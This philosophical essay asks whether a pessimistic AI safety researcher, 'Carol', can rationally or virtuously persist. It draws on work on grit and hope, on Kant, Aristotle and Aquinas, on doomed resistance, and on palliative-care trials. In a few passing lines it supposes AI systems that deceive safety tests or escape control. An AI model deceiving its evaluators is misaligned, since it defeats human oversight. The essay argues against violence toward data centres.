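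For example, a student who hasn't chosen a subject can reasonably rule out English after one disastrous grade. If she commits to physics and then does badly in a physics exam, she needs much more evidence than that to conclude that she can't do physics. She should still remember the result and change how she studies, and if enough bad results follow, she should sharply lower her estimate of her chances.

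A commitment doesn't change the evidence a person had before making it. Morton and Paul imagine an adult who has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes, has never managed it, and now resolves to become a world-class runner. Her failed attempts already show that she won't succeed, and her resolution doesn't change that.

Morton and Paul also doubt that everyone should reason in this way. A poor student who stays in a class and fails it may lose his funding and have to leave college, while a richer student would only be embarrassed. The psychologist Claude Steele reported an anecdote about Princeton, where advisers told students struggling in organic chemistry to drop the course and retake it later or somewhere easier. Most white and Asian students agreed. Black students more often kept going, and often got a low grade that hurt their chances of getting into medical school. Other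 research has found worse health among determined people who face money troubles and discrimination. Morton and Paul suggest that people who face severe scarcity or discrimination may do better to stay alert to signs that effort won't be enough. They blame the injustice rather than the people who face it, and say that the question needs more research.

Radoilska (2023), in *Is Grit Irrational for Akratic Agents?*, objects that this advice is worst for those who most need protection from despair. She describes three fictional people with addictions, based on a psychiatrist's long experience. One of them, Amy, stops using heroin while she is pregnant, finds caring for her baby much harder than she expected, and relapses. Radoilska thinks such people fail because they treat every setback as proof that they can't succeed. They also forget how hard their task is, like a driver who skids while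 crossing a frozen lake under gunfire and wrongly concludes that she can't drive.

What a person would be giving up matters a great deal here. A student who drops chemistry can take it again next summer, but Amy has no easier version of recovery to switch to. Carol is like the student if she could leave a failing project for a better one, but she is like Amy if her only alternative is to give up on safety altogether. A researcher who depends on short grants also has more reason to heed bad news than a colleague with savings and a permanent job.

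### Whether success is up to the agent

Marušić (2022), in *No Grit without Freedom*, agrees that a person can rationally hold out against discouraging evidence, but not that commitment is what makes it rational. He compares a graduate student who keeps submitting papers to a top journal with a gambler who keeps playing a slot machine. Even if their chances are similar and both are firmly committed, the student's persistence looks sensible and the gambler's looks foolish. Marušić argues that this is because the student can affect whether she succeeds, by writing a better paper, while the gambler can only put in another coin.

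He also finds two faults in Morton and Paul's account. First, a commitment can't change how a person reads the evidence she already has, so it only helps with evidence she hadn't considered. The less she looked into a project beforehand, the more grit she may have afterwards, which seems backwards. Second, she can't use the account to justify her belief to others. If a bookmaker asks why she expects to succeed where so many others failed, she can't reply that she uses a demanding standard of evidence because it's useful to her, since that would be a reason to want the belief and wouldn't show that it's true.

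Marušić thinks someone asking whether she will succeed at a difficult task should answer as the person who has to do the work, not as a spectator estimating her chances. As far as success is up to her, the question is partly about what to do. He thinks she should treat past failures as information about how difficult the task is and look for a new approach. He adds that this may be easier among people who share her outlook.

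The bookmaker has a good reply, though. If he knows she is talented and will work hard, he can include that in his odds. Because she is free, she has to decide what to do rather than just predict it, but it's less clear that this entitles her to a different forecast from his.

On Marušić's view, Carol can be confident about things that are largely up to her, such as whether she designs a better experiment. She has little control over whether rival countries obey a treaty, so she should be about as pessimistic about that as anyone else with the same information. Morton and Paul's account can't restore her confidence either, since she had considered the bad odds before she committed. It can only stop her from overreacting to what happens next.

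Someone who doubts that her safety work will succeed can still have a good reason to continue. Morton and Paul say that persisting looks obstinate when other good options are much more likely to succeed, unless a person values her goal far more than the alternatives. Most aspiring novelists would also be quite happy as lawyers, but someone who thinks that everybody she loves may die has no comparable second choice. Her care for them makes the long odds worth accepting, and her confidence in success matters little.

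### Hope without a change in belief

Rioux (2022), in *Hope as a Source of Grit*, suggests how hope could affect what is rational without changing beliefs. Gabriel and Jules have each written a first novel, and the same six publishers have rejected both. They want success equally and agree about the odds. Jules gives up, but Gabriel's hope keeps him going. Rioux thinks both can be rational, because Gabriel pays more attention to how good success would be and less to how unlikely it is. He therefore cares more about having a chance of something wonderful than about being fairly sure of something decent.

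She explains this with Lara Buchak's theory of *risk-weighted expected utility*. Suppose that a novelist who carries on has a 50% chance of ending up very poor, a 25% chance of ending up merely poor, and a 25% chance of success. Let these outcomes be worth 0, 20 and 100 to him, and let a safe job be worth 35. One way to work out the expected value of carrying on is to start with the worst outcome and add each improvement, multiplied by the chance of getting at least that far:

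0 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 80 = 30

That is less than 35, so he should take the job. Buchak allows people to give chances more or less weight than this. A person who likes risk might use the square root of each chance:

0 + 0.71 × 20 + 0.5 × 80 ≈ 54

A person who dislikes risk might use the square:

0 + 0.25 × 20 + 0.0625 × 80 = 10

Gabriel could be the first of these people and Jules the second. They can agree about every fact and value and still rationally act differently.

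The philosopher Cheshire Calhoun worried that people who focus on their goal will ignore discouraging news. Rioux rightly replies that a person can think about the odds less often and still change course when the odds get worse, but admits that this is hard to do.

Rioux's account is the only one so far on which Carol's lack of hope can by itself make her persistence irrational. If her work has the higher expected value, she can rationally choose it without any hope. But suppose the expected values slightly favour a safe job, as they did for the novelist. Bob, who has the same forecast but thinks mostly about what success would mean, could then rationally stay, while Carol, who thinks mostly about the odds, should leave.

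This approach also can't help much when the chances are tiny. Weighting chances by their square roots treats one in a million as one in a thousand, which leaves a person vulnerable to Pascal's mugger, who asks for money in exchange for an implausible promise of a huge reward. Rioux accepts that when the odds are very low, giving up is often better even for a hopeful person. Gabriel risks his own career, whereas a safety researcher whose work might backfire also risks the lives of other people, who may be less willing to take that risk than she is.

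### Kant: duty before hope

Immanuel Kant thought that people can have a duty to work for a goal before they have any reason to expect success. In his 1793 essay *On the Common Saying*, he replied to Moses Mendelssohn, who believed that humanity as a whole never makes lasting moral progress. Kant held that each generation has a duty to help make later ones better. The duty would lapse if progress were proved impossible, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but a long history of failure doesn't prove that. People don't accept past failure as a reason to abandon a technical aim such as travel by balloon, and Kant thought it was an even worse reason to abandon a moral one. He concluded that the duty stands and that those who have it may hope to succeed.

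This puts the burden of proof on the pessimist. Pettit justifies hope by its usefulness, but for Kant the duty comes first and makes hope permissible. Carol already has her reason to act, and a forecast of 5%, or even 0.2%, doesn't remove it. She is entitled to hope but doesn't. That may be a pity, but it isn't irrational.

In *Defying Democratic Despair*, Jakob Huber uses Kant's argument against political despair. Citizens know their own vote or protest will hardly matter and the result depends on millions of strangers, so they may start to think taking part is pointless. Hope can stop despair from weakening their commitment, even if it isn't their reason for taking part.

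Andrew Chignell applies a similar argument to shoppers in *Hope and Despair at the Kantian Chicken Factory*. Kagan tried to show that a shopper who refuses to buy a chicken has a real chance of affecting how many the farm raises. Chignell considers shoppers who still can't believe this and may become so demoralised that they stop acting on their principles. If they can't rule out that their choices matter, they may hope that they do, and this hope can help them stay firm. Kant similarly worried that a righteous atheist who sees good people suffer and die like everyone else may in time lose some respect for morality. So he didn't think that duty makes hope unnecessary. Carol may not have the strength to continue without hope, even though she has a reason to.

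The argument's weakness is that very little is provably impossible. Nobody can prove, for example, that writing polite letters to AI companies won't save the world. Kant's reasoning can defend Carol's goal, but to choose a project and decide how much of her life to devote to it, she still has to estimate what her work would add.

Duty and care would also differ if someone proved that humanity could not survive. Kant's duty to prevent the catastrophe would lapse, and so would any hope of preventing it. Carol would have no reason to continue her research, but she would still care about the people around her and could still do things for them in the time left.

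## Virtue ethics: courage, steadfastness and knowing when to stop

Kant would ask whether Carol has a duty to carry on, while virtue ethicists ask what kind of person carries on as she does and whether it is good to be that kind of person. In the Aristotelian tradition, a virtue is a settled disposition to feel, want and act well. The same act can come from very different dispositions. One researcher might spend her weekend checking a safety test because people may die if it's wrong, while another does so because he enjoys catching his colleagues' mistakes. A virtue ethicist would admire only the first researcher, even if both found the same errors.

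Results still matter, because a person who wants to help will find out whether she is helping. A doctor who never asks how his patients got on isn't compassionate, however warmly he treats them. But virtue ethicists don't judge by results alone, because results depend so much on luck. People who drafted an AI law carefully are no less wise if the government falls and the law falls with it. Aristotle called the skill of seeing what a particular situation requires *practical wisdom*. Without it, the other virtues can do damage, as when a brave officer gets his soldiers killed.

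### Courage without hope of safety

Aristotle describes courage as a mean in how people feel fear and confidence. In *The motive of courage and the vices opposed to courage*, a section of his *Nicomachean Ethics*, the coward fears the wrong things, or fears in the wrong way, and lacks confidence. The rash person is overconfident about things that really are dangerous. He is also something of a boaster, eager before the fight and inclined to back away once it starts, whereas brave people are quiet beforehand and keen when the moment comes. Somebody who feared nothing at all, not even earthquakes or the waves, would be a sort of madman. (Aristotle had heard this about the Celts.)

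Fear should be proportionate to the danger, so a great deal of it may be right. If Carol's forecast is sound, her fear isn't cowardice, and a colleague who is calm only because he has never looked at the evidence isn't brave.

In the same passage, Aristotle calls the coward a despairing sort of person and says that confidence is the mark of a hopeful disposition. This doesn't count against Carol, because his coward despairs from fearing everything. In *Courage is concerned with feelings of fear and confidence in battle*, Aristotle also describes a brave man at sea who has given up hope of safety and hates the thought of dying this way, yet is fearless. Experienced sailors on the same ship are calm because they expect to survive. Thomas Aquinas, who built on Aristotle in the thirteenth century, argues in *Fortitude* that people who face a danger because they have good reason to think they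 will overcome it act as a brave person would, but don't yet show the virtue. So Alice, who thinks her plan is 80% likely to work, needs less courage to pursue it than Carol does.

Aristotle adds that people show courage where they can use their skill or where death would be noble, and drowning offers neither. Carol can at least use her skill. But courage in Aristotle's strict sense concerns death in battle, and Carol's work puts her in no extra danger. Aquinas extends courage to someone who stays with a sick friend despite the risk of a deadly infection, but Carol mostly risks a wasted career and many unhappy evenings. She needs something closer to what Aquinas calls perseverance. Catholic Treasury Network's *Perseverance*, a summary of his teaching, defines perseverance as holding out against the weariness that comes from the effort itself, and constancy as holding out against outside pressure,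 such as ridicule.

Motive matters as well. Aristotle denies that people are brave if they face death only to escape something painful. On his view, a researcher who works every waking hour so that she never has to think about the forecast is also running away, even if she looks heroic to her colleagues.

### Hope between despair and presumption

In *The irascible passions, and first, of hope and despair*, Aquinas says that people hope for a future good that is difficult but possible to get. He includes difficulty, which the standard account doesn't mention, because he thinks nobody hopes for trifles within easy reach. A person in despair has the same desire but thinks the thing is out of reach and recoils from it. Aquinas thinks that even dogs feel hope and despair, since a dog will chase a hare that is close and ignore one that is too far away.

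He also describes hope, in the sense of relying on God's help, as a virtue with a vice on either side. One of these vices is despair, which is sinful because it rests on a falsehood, such as the belief that God won't forgive a sinner who repents. But in *Of Despair* he says that a physician who despairs of healing a patient commits no sin, and neither does a man who despairs of ever getting rich, so how bad despair is depends on the belief behind it. *Aquinas on the moral neutrality of the passion of despair* defends a similar view against the scholar Michael Miller, who held that despair always works towards an evil end. For example, a climber who at two in the afternoon despairs of reaching the summit may get down before dark.

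By this standard, Carol may despair of a plan that can't work. It's harder to defend her if she treats a 5% chance as zero, since that belief would be false. Aquinas also thought that despair often comes from sloth, by which he meant a sadness so heavy that a person can't believe she will ever rise to anything good. He observed that sad people don't easily think about anything except sad things. So Carol should ask where her forecast came from. If it drops from 5% to 1% during a bad February when little has happened in AI, her mood probably caused the drop.

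The opposite vice is presumption, or hope out of proportion. Aquinas says in *Presumption* that some people attempt things beyond their powers because they want glory, and that new things attract them most because these win the most admiration. Most research fields have someone who plans to solve the entire problem alone with a theory nobody else understands. Other presumptuous people count on God for what he won't give, such as forgiveness without repentance. A rough secular equivalent is an AI company that builds a system it can't control and assumes somebody will find a way to control it in time.

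A bleak forecast can also be an excuse for not trying. Aquinas uses the word *pusillanimity*, or smallness of soul, for refusing to do what is within one's power. His example in *Of Pusillanimity* is the servant in the Gospels who buried his master's money instead of trading with it. He attributes it partly to fear of failing at something one wrongly believes too difficult, and partly to laziness about finding out what one can do. A gifted engineer who says that AI safety is hopeless and goes back to working in advertising may be right about the odds and still be pusillanimous if he could have done something useful. He couldn't have prevented the whole catastrophe alone, but he might have been able to build a better test for dangerous systems.

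### Effort without optimism

More recent writers have defended effort without relying on God or on any expectation of success. In *The Myth of Sisyphus*, Albert Camus takes an extreme example from Greek legend. Zeus condemned Sisyphus to push a boulder up a mountain for ever, and it rolls back down each time he reaches the top. Camus asks his readers to imagine Sisyphus happy. Sisyphus is an odd model for Carol, because nobody would be better off if the boulder stayed up.

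Mares (2025), in *Imagine Sisyphus happy*, also mentions Camus's novel *The Plague*, which offers a better example than Sisyphus. Dr Rieux keeps treating the sick because it's his duty, though he has little hope of saving them and expects endless defeat. His friend Tarrou helps because he thinks anyone who does nothing has sided with the plague. Their work makes sense in a way that Sisyphus's doesn't, since a dying patient is better off with a doctor than without one.

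Jonathan Lear's *Radical Hope* (2006) is about the Crow, a Native American people who lost the way of life that had given their virtues meaning. A Crow warrior could show courage by planting a stick in the ground during a battle and refusing to retreat past it. After the Crow moved to a reservation in the 1880s, there were no more battles, so nobody could be brave in that way. Their chief, Plenty Coups, still led them in the hope that some good way of living would emerge. Lear calls this hope radical because those who have it lack the concepts to describe what they hope for.

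Carol doesn't have that problem, because she knows she wants people to go on living. Mara van der Lugt, a philosopher at the University of St Andrews, makes a similar point about climate change. According to New Humanist's *Why pessimists are best at finding hope in the darkness*, she admires Lear's account but thinks today "we know what we have to do". Lear's account may be more useful to people who expect humanity to survive AI but lose its role, so that being a good doctor or mathematician no longer means what it did.

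Van der Lugt's *Hopeful Pessimism* (2025) is mainly about climate activists who expect to lose. She argues that pessimists expect bad things without thinking them inevitable, so they need not give up. Mares quotes her as saying that "from the pessimistic premise the defeatist conclusion does not follow". She worries more about optimists, who depend on victories and struggle when they stop. Optimistic campaigning is "quick to burn up, quick to burn out", a phrase quoted in New Humanist.

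She names two kinds of hope after two versions of a painting by G. F. Watts, one green and one blue. Green hope is an expectation that things will go well, much like Akash's epistemic hope. Blue hope is closer to what the Czech dissident Václav Havel described as the certainty that something makes sense however it turns out. People with blue hope act because the thing has to be done, and they can feel terrible while doing it, so Carol could have this kind of hope.

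Not all of this applies to AI. Van der Lugt dislikes comparisons between climate change and a comet that wipes out life on Earth, because warming is neither sudden nor total. Every tonne of carbon dioxide that stays in the ground prevents some suffering, so activists who miss all their targets have still achieved something. Human extinction is much more like the comet. If it happens, a safety programme that got nine-tenths of the way will have prevented nothing. (Many other harms from AI, such as fraud, do come in degrees, and people who work on those are in much the same position as the climate activists.)

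It also isn't clear that optimism is the more fragile motive. People notice when optimists lose heart and leave the movement, but not when pessimists see no point in joining. The pessimists who do join are probably unusually tough, so comparing them with the average optimistic activist makes pessimism look more durable than it is. A fair comparison would include everyone who cared about the problem, even those who never joined.

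Rochelle, in *Espérer à l'ère de la crise climatique*, a French review of van der Lugt's book, doubts that pessimism can be a virtue. If it means weighing the evidence and finding that things look bad, it's just ordinary reasoning. If it means expecting the worst whatever the evidence, it lacks the clear-sightedness that van der Lugt wants pessimists to have. Rochelle suggests thinking of pessimism as a set of virtues, including moral courage and intellectual honesty. That seems right, but it implies that the forecast itself doesn't make a pessimist admirable. Nobody deserves credit for saying 5% rather than 50%, though they may deserve some for how honestly they reached the number and for what they did next.

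### Is hope without optimism empty?

*Hope Without God?*, a review in the American religious magazine *First Things*, is much more hostile. The reviewer argues that if activists really believe it's too late to do anything meaningful about warming, their hope is irrational and they are rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. If they don't really believe it, their hope has a chance of coming true and is no longer pessimistic. The reviewer adds that they might be using the climate for other political ends, or to show off their virtue. Van der Lugt draws on *The Lord of the Rings*, where Sam keeps going after he realises that he and Frodo probably won't come home. The reviewer replies that Tolkien's hope is Christian and looks to another world, and that without God, "hope" is only a slogan.

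The argument about deck chairs doesn't apply to most of the people it is aimed at. Someone who gives success a 5% chance doesn't think it's too late, and isn't secretly an optimist either. The reviewer's dilemma works only against people who say that nothing they do can make any difference, as some activists do. Even for them, whether acting is pointless depends on what they do. Moving deck chairs on the *Titanic* helps nobody, but sitting with a frightened child helps the child, even though the ship still sinks.

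The complaint about the word "hope" is more persuasive. If blue hope means doing what is right whatever happens, "determination" or "duty" would describe it just as well, and "hope" makes it sound more comforting than it is. But the idea wouldn't be empty under a plainer name. Dr Rieux has a reason to treat his patients because they are ill and he is a doctor. The reviewer would need an argument about the whole basis of morality to show that this reason disappears without God, and the short book review doesn't provide one. Believers do have grounds that Rieux lacks for thinking that good work is never finally wasted. People who don't share that belief may envy it, but lacking it is hardly a reason to stop treating patients.

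### Resistance that cannot succeed

Philosophers who write about war and self-defence have to judge doomed acts more strictly, because these acts often involve killing. Many of them accept a *success condition*, under which harming an attacker is justified as defence only if it has a reasonable chance of averting the threat. Just war theorists apply a similar rule to states. Buzar, discussing the war in Ukraine, notes that the rule can seem unjust because it appears to forbid a weaker country from fighting for its survival.

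In April 1943, Jews in the Warsaw Ghetto took up arms rather than go to the Treblinka death camp. *Honorable Survivors* (Hereth, 2022) quotes the philosopher Daniel Statman on why this is a puzzle. The fighters knew they were almost certain to die, and according to Statman they weren't trying to save their lives. One of their leaders said they were fighting for "three lines in history". Under the success condition, they seem to have had no right to kill Germans in self-defence. Statman finds that conclusion shocking, as nearly everyone would.

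His solution is that they were defending their honour. The Germans treated them as objects, and by fighting back, even though they lost, they showed the Germans, themselves and anyone watching that they were not. Statman thinks such determined resistance necessarily succeeds, because resisting is itself a way of asserting one's honour. *Against Moral Taint* similarly concludes that honour is the best candidate for the interest that futile self-defence protects.

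Bowen (2016), in *Necessity and Liability*, tests this answer on another case from the same debate. A woman cannot stop a man from raping her, but she can break his wrist. Bowen agrees that it seems wrong to condemn her for doing so, but doubts that honour explains why. By the time she can act, the man has already treated her as an object, so she is reasserting her honour rather than preventing an attack on it. If that justified breaking his wrist, it would also justify doing so the next day if she found him in a bar, which looks more like revenge than defence.

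Bowen also doubts that honour can justify very much harm. Suppose a man is trying to kill a woman, but she could safely walk away and call the police. Perhaps she may break his leg to defend her honour, but it's hard to believe that she may kill him for it. The fighters in Warsaw had no safe way out. But if honour was the only thing they could still defend, Statman has to explain how it could justify killing.

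If the purpose is to send a message, why does the message have to hurt anybody? Gandhi's followers stayed peaceful despite British brutality on the Salt March, and few people think they lost their honour by it. Statman replies that Gandhi had overcome his concern for honour altogether. Bowen thinks this misses the point, because if people can learn not to need violent displays of honour, they ought to.

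Hereth puts Statman in a dilemma. If people who don't fight back lose their honour, then many victims of rape and of the Holocaust lost theirs, which is a repugnant conclusion. If they keep it, nobody needs to injure an attacker to protect it, and unnecessary harm isn't justified. Statman could say that fighting back affirms a person's honour without implying that others lost theirs. But he would then have to answer Bowen's question about why affirming it requires violence. Hereth admits that giving up on honour may also have a repugnant result, because it may mean that the woman was wrong to break the man's wrist. Most people will probably remain surer that she and the Warsaw fighters did nothing wrong than they are of any theory about why.

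Doomed resistance can also cost other people their lives. Yad Vashem, Israel's Holocaust memorial, has the testimony of Baruch Shub, who fled the Radoszkowicze ghetto to join the partisans. The Germans had threatened to kill several Jews for each one who escaped. After two more young people left about a year later, the Germans executed some 350 of those who remained. Shub was haunted for the rest of his life by the thought that he had left recklessly.

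Weapons also cost money. Marek Edelman, a commander in Warsaw, recalled that a revolver cost between 3,000 and 15,000 zlotys, while hiding a person outside the ghetto cost between 2,000 and 5,000. His interviewer calculated that the price of one gun would have paid to hide someone for a month. Edelman replied that the fighters never faced that choice, and that perhaps it was better they hadn't.

### What carries over to research and advocacy

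Most safety work needs no such justification. The success condition applies to acts that would otherwise be wrong, such as shooting someone, but Carol wrongs nobody by designing a test or writing to her member of parliament. She may do either even with a one in a million chance of success, though the odds affect whether it's a wise use of her time.

The condition becomes relevant again when she puts other people at risk. If she builds a dangerous system to study it, the people it could hurt are entitled to ask how likely the study is to help. Violence would be far harder to justify, even for someone who expects AI to kill everyone. The people inside a data centre aren't soldiers clearing a ghetto, and someone who attacked it as a last stand for human dignity could send the same message through research or advocacy. By Bowen's reasoning, having those peaceful options counts heavily against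 violence.

Hereth's point about survivors also applies here. We can admire people who keep going without asking the same of anyone else. If Carol's persistence is honourable, it doesn't follow that a friend who leaves the field to teach chemistry has lost her honour. Even Hay, a philosopher who defends a duty to resist oppression, leaves people a lot of freedom in how they resist. Hereth reports that Hay thinks recognising that her situation is wrong may be enough for someone who can do nothing else.

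Honour is a poor guide for choosing a project, though. A useless experiment can satisfy Carol's wish to show that humanity didn't go quietly, just as it can satisfy her wish to be able to say she tried, so she also needs an aim she can fail at.

### Virtues that harm the people who have them

Aristotle thought that virtues normally help people to live well. Lisa Tessman argues in *Burdened Virtues* (2005) that this may not be true for people fighting oppression. They may need fierce anger, a readiness to sacrifice themselves, or a loyalty to the cause that leaves little room for doubt. Tessman calls these traits burdened virtues. They may be the best traits to have in a bad situation, but they can ruin the life of the person who has them.

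Tessman's most relevant example for Carol is sensitivity to other people's suffering. Aristotle would look for a mean between too little and too much, but Tessman doesn't think there is a comfortable one. There is so much suffering in the world that anyone who gives it the attention it deserves will be in anguish, and she can protect herself only by ignoring people who need help.

Testimony from the ghettos shows what such a burden can be like, though it wasn't collected to illustrate her theory. Abba Kovner, a commander in the Vilna Ghetto underground, couldn't take his mother with him when he left to fight in the forest, and the Germans murdered her. Yad Vashem quotes a poem in which he imagines other people's mothers greeting him as a son while his own says nothing. Hasia Taubes, who also escaped from a ghetto, years later called leaving a mother "moral bankruptcy".

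Some of the traits that make AI safety researchers good at their work could hurt them in a similar way, although they aren't an oppressed group and most of them could find another job within a month. A researcher whose job is to imagine how a system might deceive her may find it hard to stop when she gets home. Someone who has trained herself to distrust good news may also distrust it in her marriage.

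If Tessman is right, Carol's misery doesn't show that she lacks a virtue Bob has. It also doesn't show that she cares more than he does. Colleagues who treat suffering as proof of commitment will encourage people to suffer, and may drive away calmer people who would have done the work just as well. Since a virtue ethicist cares about how Carol's life goes, the damage to her counts against her staying, even if the work is good.

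### When to stop

Aquinas treats perseverance as a mean too. In *The vices opposed to perseverance*, the soft person abandons something good because it's difficult, and the pertinacious person holds on longer than he should. But Aquinas doesn't call people soft for yielding to a heavy blow, just as a wall isn't soft because it falls to a battering ram. A researcher who leaves because she can no longer sleep or look after her children hasn't shown a lack of perseverance.

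He thinks people hold on too long because they want to display their own excellence. This is hard to spot in oneself, since vanity and devotion can make someone work equally long hours. It may help Carol to ask how she would feel if a rival solved her problem tomorrow. If she wants the problem solved, she should be mostly delighted, though a bit of envy is forgivable. If she would look for reasons why the solution doesn't count, she has probably come to care more about being the one who solves it.

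Aristotle distinguishes stubborn people from self-controlled people by what they refuse to yield to. In *Self-control compared with dispositions that seem similar*, another section of the *Ethics*, self-controlled people hold out against feelings and desires, but a good argument can persuade them. Stubborn people hold out against arguments, often while giving in to their desires. They enjoy winning, and it pains them to see their decisions overturned. So Carol shows self-control if she keeps working through a gloomy week, but she is being stubborn if she carries on unchanged after a colleague shows her that a deceptive system could easily pass her test. Morton and Paul allowed a committed person to demand more evidence than an outsider would before giving up, but a stubborn person never accepts that there is enough.

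Abandoning a resolution can even be admirable. Aristotle's example comes from Sophocles' play *Philoctetes*, in which Odysseus persuades the young Neoptolemus to trick a wounded man out of his bow. Neoptolemus agrees but can't keep up the lie, because he thinks it noble to tell the truth. Aristotle doesn't count this as a lack of self-control, because the resolution he broke was a bad one.

Practical wisdom doesn't set a number of failures after which everyone should quit, and two sensible people could disagree about Carol. It does require her to be clear about what she would be quitting. She can drop a method and keep the project, drop the project and stay in the field, or leave the field and still care about the problem, perhaps by giving money or voting with it in mind. Leaving an employer that adds to the danger also raises questions of integrity. People who talk about "giving up" often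 don't distinguish between these choices, so abandoning a bad experiment feels like abandoning humanity. But a practically wise person changes the means because she still wants the end.

Carol will find it easier to judge fairly if she decides before an experiment which result would persuade her to drop the method. She might write this down and ask someone with nothing at stake to read it. If she gets that result, she should publish it with an honest account of what went wrong. A vain researcher would find this very hard, but it would keep others from spending two years on the same mistake.

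## Care ethics: looking after what one may not be able to save

When a woman visits her dying father, care ethicists start with his fear, his loneliness and his dependence on her, and ask how well she responds to them. Virtue ethicists would ask instead what the visits show about her character.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* credits this approach mainly to the psychologist Carol Gilligan and the philosopher Nel Noddings, who developed it in the 1980s. Both thought moral philosophy had a male bias. Philosophers had written much more about rights and fair rules, which suit independent adults dealing with each other, than about bringing up a child or nursing a parent. Gilligan argued that women more often than men see moral problems as matters of attachment. According to *Care*, an encyclopedia article, people who reason this way mainly try to avoid hurting or abandoning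 anyone and to protect relationships. Psychologists have disputed Gilligan's claim about women and men ever since, but care ethics doesn't depend on it.

Noddings puts feeling with another person ahead of principles. *Feminist Ethics*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with a parent who hears a baby cry. The parent shares the baby's feeling that something is wrong, goes to the baby and says something soothing, and only then tries to work out what the matter is. Virginia Held judges whole relationships by whether they show values such as attentiveness, empathy and trustworthiness. Randall (2018), in *Values in Good Caring Relations*, objects that Held's list of seven values leaves out competence. The omission is serious in Carol's case because an attentive, empathetic and trustworthy researcher can still design a test that dangerous systems pass.

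### The four phases of care

The political theorist Joan Tronto defines care as everything people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. In *Care*, she divides it into four phases: caring about, taking care of, care-giving and care-receiving. She matches each phase with a virtue.

Suppose an old man has stopped eating. His neighbour notices that he has lost weight, which takes *attentiveness*. She decides to do something herself rather than assume that his family will deal with it, which is *responsibility*. She needs *competence* to cook something he can swallow. Finally, she checks whether he has eaten it and reconsiders what to do if he hasn't, because good care includes *responsiveness* to the person who receives it.

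She can do all this well even if the old man never recovers. Carol has managed the first two phases by noticing a need and taking responsibility for it, but the last is much harder for her. The old man can say that the soup is too salty, but the people Carol wants to protect can't tell her whether her test works, and if it doesn't, they may be dead before anyone finds out. The best substitute is probably to ask colleagues to build a system that ought to fail the test and see whether it passes.

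### What care aims at when there is no cure

Doctors and nurses have developed a medical specialty for looking after patients they cannot cure. *Attitudes and referral patterns of lung cancer specialists in Europe* quotes a definition that gives the goal of palliative care as "the best quality of life for patients and their families". While a cancer specialist mostly wants to know whether the tumour is shrinking, a palliative nurse wants to know whether the patient can sleep, whether he is in pain, what he understands about his illness and how his wife is coping.

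The patient's death therefore doesn't mean that his palliative care failed. It failed if he died in pain that someone could have relieved, or in intensive care when he had asked to be at home. A kind but careless nurse won't meet this demanding standard.

Patients can also go on hoping. A man who knows he won't recover may hope for a week without nausea, or to live until his daughter's wedding, and his family may hope that he won't be frightened at the end. On the standard account, these all count as hopes. He may also hope for a miraculous cure, and nobody needs to talk him out of it unless that hope leads him to accept treatment that will only make him sicker.

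*Early Integrated Palliative Care Improved Cancer Patients' Quality of Life*, an article for clinicians, reports that cancer teams may hesitate to offer palliative care because they fear it will reduce patients' hope, making them depressed and their treatment less effective.

### The 2010 lung cancer trial and what came after

*Early Palliative Care for Patients with Metastatic Non–Small-Cell Lung Cancer* (Temel, Greer and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial that bears on this fear. The researchers recruited 151 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston within eight weeks of a diagnosis that usually left people less than a year to live. All received ordinary cancer treatment. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to also see a palliative care doctor or nurse within three weeks, and then at least monthly until they died. The other 74 saw the palliative team only if they, their family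 or their cancer doctor asked.

By week 12, 27 patients had died, and 107 of the rest filled in the questionnaires. On a quality of life scale from 0 to 136, the palliative care group averaged 98.0 and the other group 91.5. In the palliative care group, 16% had symptoms of depression, compared with 38% of the other group, although about the same share of both groups had started antidepressants. Among those who later died, 33% of the palliative care group had received aggressive treatment near the end, such as chemotherapy in their last two weeks, compared with 54% of the others. Yet the palliative care group lived longer, with a median of 11.6 months against 8.9.

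The trial counts against the prediction that early palliative care makes people depressed. It didn't measure hope, so it can't show that these patients kept theirs. It also took place in one hospital, and everyone knew who was in which group. The palliative care patients got more attention, and Temel and colleagues accept that a later trial should give the comparison group the same amount.

Later trials gave more mixed results. Temel, Greer and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Early Integrated Palliative Care*, followed 350 patients with lung or digestive cancers. They found no clear gain in quality of life at week 12, their main measure, but found one at week 24. In the palliative care group, 30% of patients discussed with their cancer doctor what they would want if they were dying, compared with 15% in the other group. A larger trial at several hospitals, *Multisite, Randomized Trial of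 Early Integrated Palliative and Oncology Care* (2020), was meant to confirm the benefit but couldn't. Only about half of its 391 patients completed the main questionnaire, and 15% of those who should have seen a palliative care clinician by week 12 hadn't seen one.

The longer survival is especially doubtful. *Early Incorporation to Palliative Care (EPC)* (Allende, Turcott and colleagues, 2024) reports that lung cancer patients in Mexico City lived a median of 18.1 months with early palliative care and 10.5 months without it, though their quality of life was no better. But nine patients in the comparison group never had chemotherapy, compared with three in the palliative care group, and these twelve lived for about a month. The survival advantage was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for treatment. Cochrane's *Early palliative care for adults with advanced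 cancer* (2017) combined seven trials and found a small gain in quality of life and no clear effect on depression or survival. The reviewers had little confidence in any of these results.

More recent reviews are more positive about quality of life. Johnson, Rutterford and colleagues, in *Benefits of specialist palliative care by identifying active ingredients of service composition*, pooled 39 trials covering many illnesses and found a moderate benefit. At two weeks, a service had to treat 69 patients for one more to have a meaningfully better quality of life, but by three months it had to treat only 15. Creangă-Murariu, Froicu and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, counted benefits in 32 of 41 cancer trials, but warn that patients usually knew which care they were getting and reported on their own feelings, so their expectations could have influenced their answers. It's fairly safe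 to say that palliative care makes many dying people's lives somewhat better, but much less safe to say that it makes them longer.

### If the catastrophe happens anyway

Palliative care can succeed without a cure because it can meet a patient's needs before he dies. Relief from pain in March is worth having even if he dies in June. But Carol's research on a test for dangerous AI doesn't improve anyone's life in the meantime, so if the catastrophe happens anyway, her work may have met no one's needs.

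It depends on what she works on. A test that misses the final disaster may already have caught a system that gave people dangerous medical advice. Delaying the catastrophe also has value. Suppose a law she helped to write has a one in a million chance of postponing it by a year. With 8 billion people alive, that's 8,000 expected years of life, even if everyone dies when the year is over. Honest information about the danger might also help people decide how to spend the time they have left, as a frank conversation with a doctor does for patients.

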